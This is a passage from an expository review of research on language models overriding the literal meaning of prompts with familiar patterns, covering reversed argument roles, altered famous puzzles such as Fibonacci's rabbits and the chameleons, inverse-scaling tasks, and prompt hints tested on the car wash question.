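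The errors in the second column are not overrides and may reflect the opposite problem, a familiar pattern that is too weak. Three of the five models gave "The child scolded the principal" a higher probability than the ordinary version, and four gave a higher probability to the tour guide chasing the lion. An override would require a strong expectation that principals scold children, which these models either lacked or failed to connect to the order of the nouns. Text may also have taught them the wrong expectation, because how often people report an event is a poor guide to how often it happens, and a tour guide chasing a lion makes a better story than the reverse.

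Kauf and colleagues also found that a sentence's score depended more on its particular words than on the plausibility of the event. The scores for a sentence and its reversal correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence with common words scored well in either order. Rewording an active sentence as a passive changed the scores fairly little (correlations of 0.79 or more), but replacing the words with near-synonyms changed them a lot (0.56 at best). A sentence's probability is therefore a poor measure of plausibility unless we compare it with the probability of another sentence made of the same words.

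### Surprisal when two nouns change places

A whole-sentence score can hide where a difference arises. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) measured surprisal at the verb alone, using sentences from experiments on people. They subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible sentence from its surprisal in the implausible one, so a larger difference means the model was more sensitive to the change. They tested seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families.

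| Change | Plausible | Implausible | Difference in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | Smallest |
| Replace a noun | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | Larger |
| Change the verb form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | Largest |

The small version of GPT-2 was not sensitive to swapped nouns. People's first reactions are similar. The N400, an electrical response in the brain that reflects how strongly a reader predicted a word, is nearly the same for "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". People can still work out afterwards who served whom, so a weak effect on prediction is compatible with correct understanding.

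The models differed from people on the "devouring" change, which had the biggest effect on every model even though the N400 does not register it quickly either. Lee and colleagues conclude that models rely on cues from specific words where people use a general notion of roles. Part of the difference may come from word frequency, because this comparison uses two different words and one may be rarer than the other.

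To find out whether the models had confused the subject with the object, Lee and colleagues examined, in each of two models, the attention head (a component that assigns attention weights) that put the most weight from the verb on its subject. In small GPT-2, this head gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 and the object less than 0.2, whether or not the nouns had been swapped. Lee and colleagues infer that the model probably distinguished the subject from the object but made poor use of this at the verb. However, in "which waitress the customer served", the subject comes right before the verb, so a head that always put the most weight on the nearest noun would produce the same figures.

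Their probes are more informative. They trained classifiers to tell from the verb's hidden state whether the verb suited the sentence. When the nouns were swapped, the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to chance for small GPT-2, while for the large version of RoBERTa it reached about 90% before falling to about 70% in the last layers. A model's predictions come from its last layer, so some of the information about roles in RoBERTa's earlier layers may never have reached its predictions.

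### The onion that chopped the chef

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, followed this process through the layers of BERT and GPT-2. They trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from ordinary sentences, and then tested the probes on nouns in unexpected roles.

When a noun was in its usual role, such as "chef" as a subject, the probes identified the role well from the earliest layers. For nouns in unusual roles, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes could identify the correct one only in later layers. An average over all sentences would hide this difference, because most nouns in ordinary text are in their usual roles.

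The stricter test swapped the subject and object, giving sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both the original and the swapped version. Since both versions contained the same words, neither the meaning of "onion" nor the other words in the sentence could explain why its classification changed. To test whether approximate position was enough, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did no better than chance on atypical nouns.

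So even BERT overrode the usual roles of words when word order required it. But the subject of a passive is usually the patient, so a model could pass this test without identifying who did what to whom.

### Lawyers, authors and paraphrases

Denning and colleagues dealt with that problem by including passives. They wrote 94 base sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They changed each one in four ways:

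| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Opposite roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The important comparison is how close a model's internal states for "The lawyer saved the author" are to those for the passive paraphrase, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and to those for the reversal, "The author saved the lawyer". If roles dominate the states, the paraphrase should be closer; if syntax dominates, the reversal should be.

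Denning and colleagues tested BERT (110 million parameters), small GPT-2 (117 million), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Persimmon (8 billion). They used models trained only to predict words because they wanted to know what models learn from prediction alone. They took the hidden state at a summary token in BERT and at the full stop in the others. In all four models, the base sentence's hidden state was closer to the reversal's than to the paraphrase's. This pattern held across layers, though the results they highlight are for the last layer.

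People did the opposite. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate how similar the two sentences in each pair were, on a scale from 1 to 100, and mixed in unrelated pairs to hide the purpose. On average, participants rated the paraphrase as much more similar to the base sentence than the reversal was. They rated the reversal as no more similar to the base sentence than the passive version with different words and opposite roles.

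### What cosine similarity misses

The result shows that roles influence these states less than syntax does, but the states may still encode roles. As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first is 3 and represents the words, the second is +2 for active or −2 for passive, and the third is +1 if the lawyer is the agent or −1 if the author is.

| Sentence | State | Cosine with the first |
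|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (3, −2, 1) | 6/14 ≈ 0.43 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (3, 2, −1) | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |

The reversal is twice as similar as the paraphrase, yet a reader can tell who saved whom from the third number. Human similarity ratings also measure something different, because raters usually take the question to be about meaning, whereas a hidden state has to hold everything that helps predict the next word.

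Denning and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and searched for roles in smaller parts of the states. They built 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a linear classifier on ten constructions to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and recipient, and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible choices. Most accuracies were below 60%, where chance was 50%. Accuracy at the best layer, in GPT-2, ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions.

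A linear classifier may be the wrong tool for this question. Denning and colleagues gave the classifier the difference between two states. If a single unit had the value +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is, that difference would be 0 when the agents match and either +2 or −2 when they don't. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so the classifier could do badly even though the unit encodes the agent perfectly, unless the sentences in each pair always came in a consistent order. Denning and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the states may encode roles in a form that a linear classifier can't find.

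The same kind of classifier did much better on BERT's attention weights. It reached 79% on the best of BERT's 144 attention heads, with little variation between constructions. In that head, verbs put more weight on the agent than on the patient in most constructions, wherever the agent appeared. About 70% of human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar. BERT did extract roles, despite its small size. Denning and colleagues could not run this analysis on the other three models because a word in those models can attend only to earlier words.

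### Roles inside larger models

All these models are old and small compared with current ones, and the tests deliberately excluded models further trained on instructions or human feedback. Denning and colleagues saw no improvement with size in their hidden-state results, but four models of different designs can't establish a trend. Kauf and colleagues tested seven left-to-right models and found that accuracy on unlikely but possible events rose steadily with size. The function of individual neurons can also change with size. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), disabling neurons associated with agents harmed smaller models but improved larger ones, though the largest had just 57 million parameters.

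Recent work on bigger models finds clearer evidence of roles. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a simple formula could replace a model's own states. Since simply adding word vectors would lose the word order, their formula first combines each word's vector *f* with a vector *r* for its role:

state = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

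The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. *W* and *b* stretch and shift the summed grids to match the model's own coordinates. For example, man could be (1, 0), dog (0, 1), agent (1, 0) and patient (0, 1). Without the verb, "the man bit the dog" then gives a grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same words in "the dog bit the man" give a different grid, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

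McCoy and colleagues found that this kind of formula closely approximates states in seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b. When they replaced a network's own state with the formula's output, its behaviour changed little. The formula even worked for "scientist" as a subject when they had fitted it only to sentences with "scientist" in other positions. They also moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This edit gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because changing the state changed the behaviour. But lawyers are as likely to be clever as doctors, so it didn't test whether the model would follow an edit that conflicts with a strong prior.

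*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, including Qwen3.6-27B. Each noun appeared as both agent and patient, in both first and second position, so position alone couldn't reveal its role. Probes on the full hidden state identified the role almost perfectly, even for noun pairs absent from their training data.

The roles were much harder to find in the "workspace", a small part of the state that researchers can translate into words. Probes did worse there than on a random part of comparable size. For a sentence about a doctor treating a nurse, the workspace may represent a doctor, a nurse and treatment, but not who treated whom. Pushing the state along a role direction changed which noun two of the models reported as the agent. But it changed how the models tied nouns to roles no more than equally strong control pushes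 did. A model's report about roles can therefore change without a matching change in how it ties nouns to roles.

Models also have more than one way to find the right participant again later. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two routes besides the one researchers had mostly thought models use, which is to store the position of the participant's group and then look there. If a text says that Ann loves pie and Ben loves jam, a model asked what Ben loves could look for the second group, look for the group that contains "Ben", or follow a pointer directly to "jam". An answer could go wrong on any of these routes even if the model had originally paired everyone correctly.

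### When the state is right and the answer is wrong

Several studies have found correct information inside models that gave wrong answers, as with Llama 3.2's counting errors. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model ranked the correct fact highest internally but systematically failed to output it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines a similar mismatch between internal information and output for pairings set up in the text, which is closer to the problem of agents and patients. It also tests whether pushing the state towards the decoded answer changes the output. However, it notes that neither decoding the state nor changing it is enough on its own to identify how the model normally uses the information to produce an answer.

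Probes can also mislead by missing information that a model has. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a result by Nadaf on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, none of three decoding methods found the answer in the hidden states, yet adding a particular vector steered the output. A failed probe, like those on GPT-2, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

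None of these results shows a model representing a reversed sentence correctly while answering as if it were the familiar one. Researchers could test for this using sentences from Emura and Sugawara, who found some that models interpreted correctly when they appeared alone but incorrectly when arithmetic was inserted between the words. Two of those models, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, have internal states that researchers can inspect. A probe could check whether the state still marks the cocktail as the agent when the model answers that the cocktail did not blend the bartender. Researchers could then strengthen that part of the state. If the answer became correct, the model had kept the literal reading but failed to use it.

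## Well-known puzzles with an altered condition

Like the question about feathers and steel, a famous puzzle has a familiar answer. It also has familiar steps for reaching that answer, because training text often includes them. If someone changes one condition, a model can still follow the old steps from start to finish and produce what looks like careful reasoning.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

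Fibonacci's puzzle begins with one newborn pair of rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, and no rabbits die. The number of pairs in month *n* is the number from the month before, plus one new pair for each pair that was already alive two months before:

F(*n*) = F(*n* − 1) + F(*n* − 2)

This gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month.

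*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the pair is permanently infertile. No new pairs are ever born, so the answer is one pair in every month. A model that answered without extended reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model did not. It treated the literal meaning as trivial and assumed that the pair must be *temporarily* infertile. Newborn rabbits in the original puzzle are also temporarily infertile, so this assumption turned the question back into Fibonacci's, and the model calculated the usual growth.

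The model's written reasoning shows that it registered the condition and set it aside, although such reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reaches its answer. The reasoning resembles the noisy-channel account, in which a reader infers that the writer probably meant something else because hardly anyone asks such a trivial question. That inference assumes a slip, but somebody who adds "permanently infertile" to a famous puzzle has almost certainly done so on purpose.

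Jang and colleagues give two similar examples. One prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but the model treated this statement as a typo. In a competition maths problem, *z* was defined as a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number with modulus 4.

### When larger models did worse

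Researchers noticed a simpler form of this error before reasoning models existed. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. The organisers attributed the larger models' worse performance on four of the winning tasks to strong priors.

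In one of these tasks, Memo Trap, the model has to give a well-known phrase a new ending. For example, it has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy", and the options are "heavy" and "fonder". In another, Redefine, a symbol is given a new meaning. For example, the model has to give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462, and the options are 4 and 3. The prompts were clear to people, who agreed with the intended answer on every item in samples of at least 50 items per task.

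Each question had two options, and a model's answer was the one it gave the higher probability. Every mistake was therefore the familiar answer, but a model that guessed would also make that mistake half the time. Only a score clearly below 50% shows that a model favors the familiar answer. On Memo Trap, most series of models got steadily worse as model size increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The results for Redefine were noisier, but the largest model in each series did worse than the smallest.

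In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the tasks with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. They also tested prompts that included a solved example, with or without written reasoning.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, no example | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
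| Memo Trap, one example | 55.1% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| Memo Trap, example with reasoning | 4.5% | 77.1% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| Redefine, no example | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Redefine, one example | 69.3% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Redefine, example with reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

Six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap, turned upward at the largest size, though Memo Trap stayed below chance. Redefine kept falling until the prompt included an example. (The smallest model's 4.5% probably reflects its inability to write out reasoning, since in those rows it had to produce the answer itself instead of choosing between two.)

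Wei and colleagues speculate that small models can neither recite the quote nor follow the instruction, medium models can only recite the quote, and the largest models can begin to follow the instruction. This explanation fits Memo Trap better than Redefine, where the smallest model scored 71.5%. Small models may have done well on Redefine by choosing a digit that appeared in the prompt, since "462" contains a 4 but no 3. If so, part of the later decline occurred because larger models stopped using a shortcut that happened to work.

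These models are now several generations old. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gave the contest's tasks to reasoning models and found little sign that longer reasoning lowered accuracy. That is encouraging, but it concerns the length of the reasoning and doesn't show whether larger models still do worse than smaller ones.

### Famous puzzles made easy

Researchers need two comparisons to show that a familiar puzzle caused an error. The model should be able to solve the original puzzle, as with the horse and the astronaut. It should also do better on the altered puzzle when the wording no longer resembles the original.

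In 2024, Williams and Huckle collected 30 easy problems that language models get wrong, including 12 logical puzzles. A collection of known failures shows that they happen, but not how often or why. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) investigated both questions in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They took 97 famous puzzles and changed each one just enough to make the answer obvious, creating what they called "unpuzzles". Each puzzle and its unpuzzle form a minimal pair, two prompts with one small difference that changes the correct answer.

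One of the original puzzles starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to be one colour, the counts of the other two colours must both reach zero, which is possible only if the starting difference between those counts is a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

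The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings they are all maroon. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 unpuzzles in new settings, keeping the logic the same. In the new version of this one, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans change allegiance when they meet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on those 64.

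| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points, which is the best estimate of how much the familiar wording lowers accuracy. On all 97 pairs, the differences in accuracy between puzzles and unpuzzles were larger. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the unpuzzles, and even o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

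However, the unpuzzle writers had instructions to keep only those that models failed, which exaggerates the drop. This selection may also inflate the gain from a new setting, because if questions are kept only when models fail one wording, models will tend to do better on any other wording.

The answers themselves are more direct evidence. Human annotators read the solutions that eight of the models gave to the 97 unpuzzles. Between 14 and 40 of each model's solutions were clear overrides, since they were wrong and nearly identical to the solution of the original puzzle. Some correct answers also showed traces of the original. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all turn maroon, but its argument used remainders after division by 3, as in the proof for the original, and did not mention that the purple and yellow ones can pair off.

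Familiar wording can't account for all the errors, because o3 still got a fifth of the questions wrong in new settings, and most other models did much worse. Malek and colleagues intended the answers to be obvious, and the chameleon example is unambiguous, but either some of the questions are less obvious than intended or the models have other difficulties with them.

### Does reasoning entrench the old solution?

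The model that answered the rabbit puzzle correctly wasn't using extended reasoning. Jang and colleagues think this is typical. They argue that reasoning models often understand an unusual condition but then override it with a familiar method. Their dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems, 34 from the American AIME competition and 50 from the MATH500 test set. They compared models with and without extended reasoning, sampling 16 answers to each question.

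The accuracies on the 80 puzzles were:

| Comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off or on | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off or on | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off or on | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off or on | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning version, R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning version, QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

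The three big drops all come from switching reasoning on in a single model. Whatever training those models had, they had it in both conditions, so the drops show an effect of reasoning at length, not of reasoning training. The last two rows are better evidence about training, because they compare a model with a version trained further to reason. There, accuracy hardly changed in one case and rose in the other. (OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini did much worse than ChatGPT-4o, but those models may differ in many other ways.)

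Jang and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only the answers that show an understanding of the conditions. By that measure, every reasoning model in their main puzzle comparison did worse, including QwQ-32B, though some differences were tiny. But plain accuracy is easier to interpret. They tested understanding by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the first 15 paragraphs of an answer resembled the correct solution, which makes it hard to separate understanding a puzzle from solving it. o4-mini also passed this test only 40% of the time, perhaps because OpenAI's models show little of their reasoning.

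Most of the puzzles that Jang and colleagues print are clear. One asks how to measure 3 gallons of water with several jugs, one of which holds 3 gallons. When a change allowed more than one plausible answer, they added an instruction, such as finding the simplest valid solution. However, all 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so the results depend heavily on how a model handles those ten. The published comparison also has no scores for the original puzzles.

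The maths problems do have a control, though only for Qwen3-32B. With reasoning on, it solved 73% of the AIME originals but 30% of the altered versions, and 86% of the MATH500 originals but 31% of the altered versions. But language models wrote the changes and did the first round of checking, and three of the six examples in the paper have faulty answers. One asks for the solutions of

(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2

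The left side simplifies to (*x* + 1)/(*x* − 1), so the only solution is 3. The official answer also includes −1, which would mean dividing by zero. Another problem is to find the least value of a sum in which one number only has to be greater than 1, so there is no least value. A human expert had reviewed the problems, and the rest may have fewer errors than the printed examples. If they don't, a model can lose marks for correct answers, and careful reasoning would make that more likely.

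Another experiment cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. Long reasoning therefore seems to help this model carry out the familiar solution, whether or not it fits the problem. With o4-mini, by contrast, more reasoning effort raised accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 27% to 39%.

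Gema and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the model. They disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One question says that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate the longer they reasoned, and the models' reasoning often began with a remark that the problem resembled a well-known paradox. When the researchers set the length of the reasoning, adding irrelevant mathematical statements tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think this is because the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise. This is good evidence that recognition was part of the problem, although even a person might suspect a mistake in a question as odd as "how many rooms".

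Reasoning models' results on the unpuzzles are also mixed. They had the four best scores on the full set, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 17 points lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash on the smaller set. It also scored 22 points lower in the new settings, so its problem was more general than over-reliance on famous puzzles.

Extended reasoning can make a model stick more firmly to a familiar solution, and this apparently happened often in Qwen3. There is much less evidence that reasoning *training* has this effect in general. A better test would compare one model before and after such training on the original puzzles, the altered puzzles, and the altered puzzles in new settings.

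### Larger models and newer models

Size alone doesn't seem to help much once a model is reasonably capable. Qwen3-235B has about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but scores nearly the same on the altered puzzles. Jang and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 without reasoning training on the altered AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 25% at 1.5 billion parameters to 51% at 7 billion, and was 49% at 14 billion and 46% at 32 billion. The differences among the last three are within the margins of error.

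Newer models do much better. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 short questions whose obvious answer is wrong, including some modelled on a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the test, scored 74.3%, close to the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.3%. Newer models differ from older ones in data and training as well as size, and they may have seen published examples of such questions.

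Extended reasoning helped a little, adding 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Opus 4.6. Tang reports that it helped with some types of question and harmed others, by up to 33 points, but each type has only five questions. Tang also says that each model answered every question ten times, yet gives a total of 300 responses per model, which means three times. If the total is right, each type has 15 responses, and a fall of 26.7 points is four of them. One or two questions could easily produce that. Asking the questions in Chinese raised Opus 4.6's score by 6 points, more than reasoning did.

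BrainBench is weaker evidence of overrides than the unpuzzles. It doesn't pair its questions with ordinary versions as a control, and Tang acknowledges that it has no formal human baseline. Some questions are also less clear than they look. One asks whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The intended answer is to call, but plenty of people would google the steps on their phone. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when your boat needs repairs, but the boat may not be fit to sail. All eight models failed three of the questions every time, possibly because they share a blind spot or because the intended answers are disputable.

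The newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, have since had successors, so the scores don't measure how often the leading models of late 2026 make these mistakes.

### When models prefer formal logic

In the rabbit puzzle, a reasoning model moved away from the words towards what it thought the writer must have meant. Reasoning models can also err in the other direction, as Ozeki, Ando and colleagues found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026). They wrote 200 short arguments and asked models whether each conclusion follows. In some of them, everyday judgment and textbook logic disagree:

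| Argument | Everyday judgment | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Two and two don't make five. So if they do make five, a blue car is parked outside. | No | Yes |
| You must tell the truth. So you must either tell the truth or lie. | No | Yes |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Yes | No |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | Yes | No |

The first argument is valid because classical logic treats "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Most people would reject it, since sums have nothing to do with cars.

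Ozeki and colleagues compared four open-weight reasoning models with three models that had no reasoning training. The reasoning models were nearly perfect when the two standards agreed, but they matched everyday judgment much less often when the standards conflicted, and almost never on arguments like the one about the blue car. When asked to think step by step, the models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgment than the reasoning models did. Some of the models that came closer shared a base model with a reasoning model, so reasoning training probably made a difference.

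It is debatable whether the formal answers are wrong. A question about whether a conclusion follows from a premise looks like a logic exercise, and in a logic class "yes" would be correct for the blue car. Everyday judgment is also less certain for some arguments, such as the one about rain.

Both kinds of error may occur because a reasoning model recognises a type of exercise and applies the usual method, whether that is Fibonacci's formula or a truth table. One Qwen3 model took the truth-table approach, rewriting "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q" and concluding that the argument was valid. On this view, the errors come from how people normally solve problems that look like the one in the prompt, rather than from what is plausible in everyday life. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

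Ozeki and colleagues also told the models which standard to use. Asking for formal logic worked well. Asking for common sense and relevance moved every model towards everyday judgment, but two of the reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, still followed formal logic about as often as everyday judgment when the two gave different answers.

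## Whether hints restore the correct reading

Ozeki and colleagues changed how their models judged an argument by telling them which standard to use. Such an instruction is a hint, a change to the prompt that should lead a system to the correct reading without stating the answer. A user can also reword the request, as Neyshabur did when he asked for a horse on an astronaut's shoulders. Other hints add a fact the system seems to have missed, warn it to read carefully, tell it to reason in a set format, or show it worked examples.

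A hint may lead to more correct answers because the model follows the wording more closely, or because the hint makes the unusual answer more likely regardless of the wording. For example, adding "make it surprising" to "a horse riding an astronaut" might put the horse on top, but it might also do so when the request is "an astronaut riding a horse". Testing only the unusual request doesn't show which effect the hint had.

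### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

This error differs from the overrides in earlier sections because the question only implies the requirement. World knowledge favours the wrong picture for "a horse riding an astronaut", but here a reader needs it to get the right answer. In both cases, a familiar pattern (in this one, that people walk short distances) still overrides the details of the request. Researchers have tested hints much more thoroughly on this kind of question than on reversed sentences.

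According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the software company Opper asked 53 models the car wash question. Eleven chose driving on a single attempt, but only five chose it in all ten further attempts, and 33 never chose it in those ten. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, so the question may be less obvious than it looks, or some people may have answered without much thought.

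Correct answers weren't always good evidence of understanding. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the correct answer, driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later attempts, it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

### A reasoning format

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several hints on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the distance changed to 100 metres. One was STAR, a reasoning format that job applicants use to structure their answers. It requires the model to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Another supplied facts about the user, including that she was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Jo ran each prompt 20 times.

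| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Role and reasoning format | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Role, format and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Role, format, facts and further background | 20 of 20 (100%) |

Jo attributes the effect of the format to its second step, where the model writes down the task. The task was about the car in all 17 correct answers from the fourth row, as in "Get your car to the car wash", and about the person in the three wrong ones. The model's own output affects what it writes next, so a task line about the car makes "drive" more likely later. This is plausible, but a model already inclined towards driving might also be more likely to write a task line about the car. The wording could then be an early sign of the right answer and not its cause.

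The format clearly beat the facts in this experiment (p = 0.001). The last two steps in the table are much less certain, because they add only two correct answers and then one. Even the combined gain, from 17 to 20 correct answers, could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23 on the same kind of test).

When the model answered wrongly, Jo also asked it how the car would get washed if the user walked. With neither the format nor the facts, the model then corrected itself in nearly every case. With the format alone, it corrected itself in two of three cases, and with both the format and the facts, it failed to do so in the only case. Jo argues that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon than a casual one, but four wrong answers with the format are too few to show this.

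The experiment tested one model on one question, and the correct answer was always to drive. So a hint that made Claude recommend driving to any destination would have produced a perfect score.

### The same format in a longer prompt

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the format in a second experiment, on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that it did much worse inside a long prompt. In a ten-line prompt, the format produced 20 correct answers out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a repeat. Jo also placed it inside the prompt of InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt runs to more than 60 lines and tells the model to play a job candidate, lead with specifics and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. With one candidate's background, the model got 0 of 20 right, and with another it got 6 of 20.

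Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt made the model answer before it reasoned. In a separate trial, the output began with a recommendation to walk, went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended with a recommendation to drive. The reasoning was good enough to reach the correct answer, but it came after the first recommendation.

That is a convincing account of one output, but the two prompts differ in many other ways, and Jo did not try moving the format or removing the instruction to lead with specifics. The experiment also did not include Sonnet 4.6 without the format, so it is unclear how much of the perfect score came from the format and how much from the newer model.

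The six correct answers in the longer prompt are also weaker than they look, because four of them recommended driving without giving the reason that makes it correct, which is that the car has to be at the car wash. Jo's scoring program searched each answer for any mention of this reason and found one in two of the six correct answers and in five of the other 14.

### Taking the requirement away

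Someone who goes to a car wash to buy a gift card can leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes requirements in this way to test whether models take them into account. A model that recommends driving because the car has to be there should change its answer when the car is no longer needed, whereas a model that simply treats driving as the safe answer will recommend it both times.

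Their first experiment used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. For each prompt, Li and colleagues calculated a score:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking and a negative one favours driving. They varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The table shows three of the models.

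| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

A score of +2.4 means that Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking to the car wash by about 11 to 1 (e^2.4 ≈ 11). The score was 3.7 lower for the car wash than for coffee, but that wasn't enough to outweigh the short distance.

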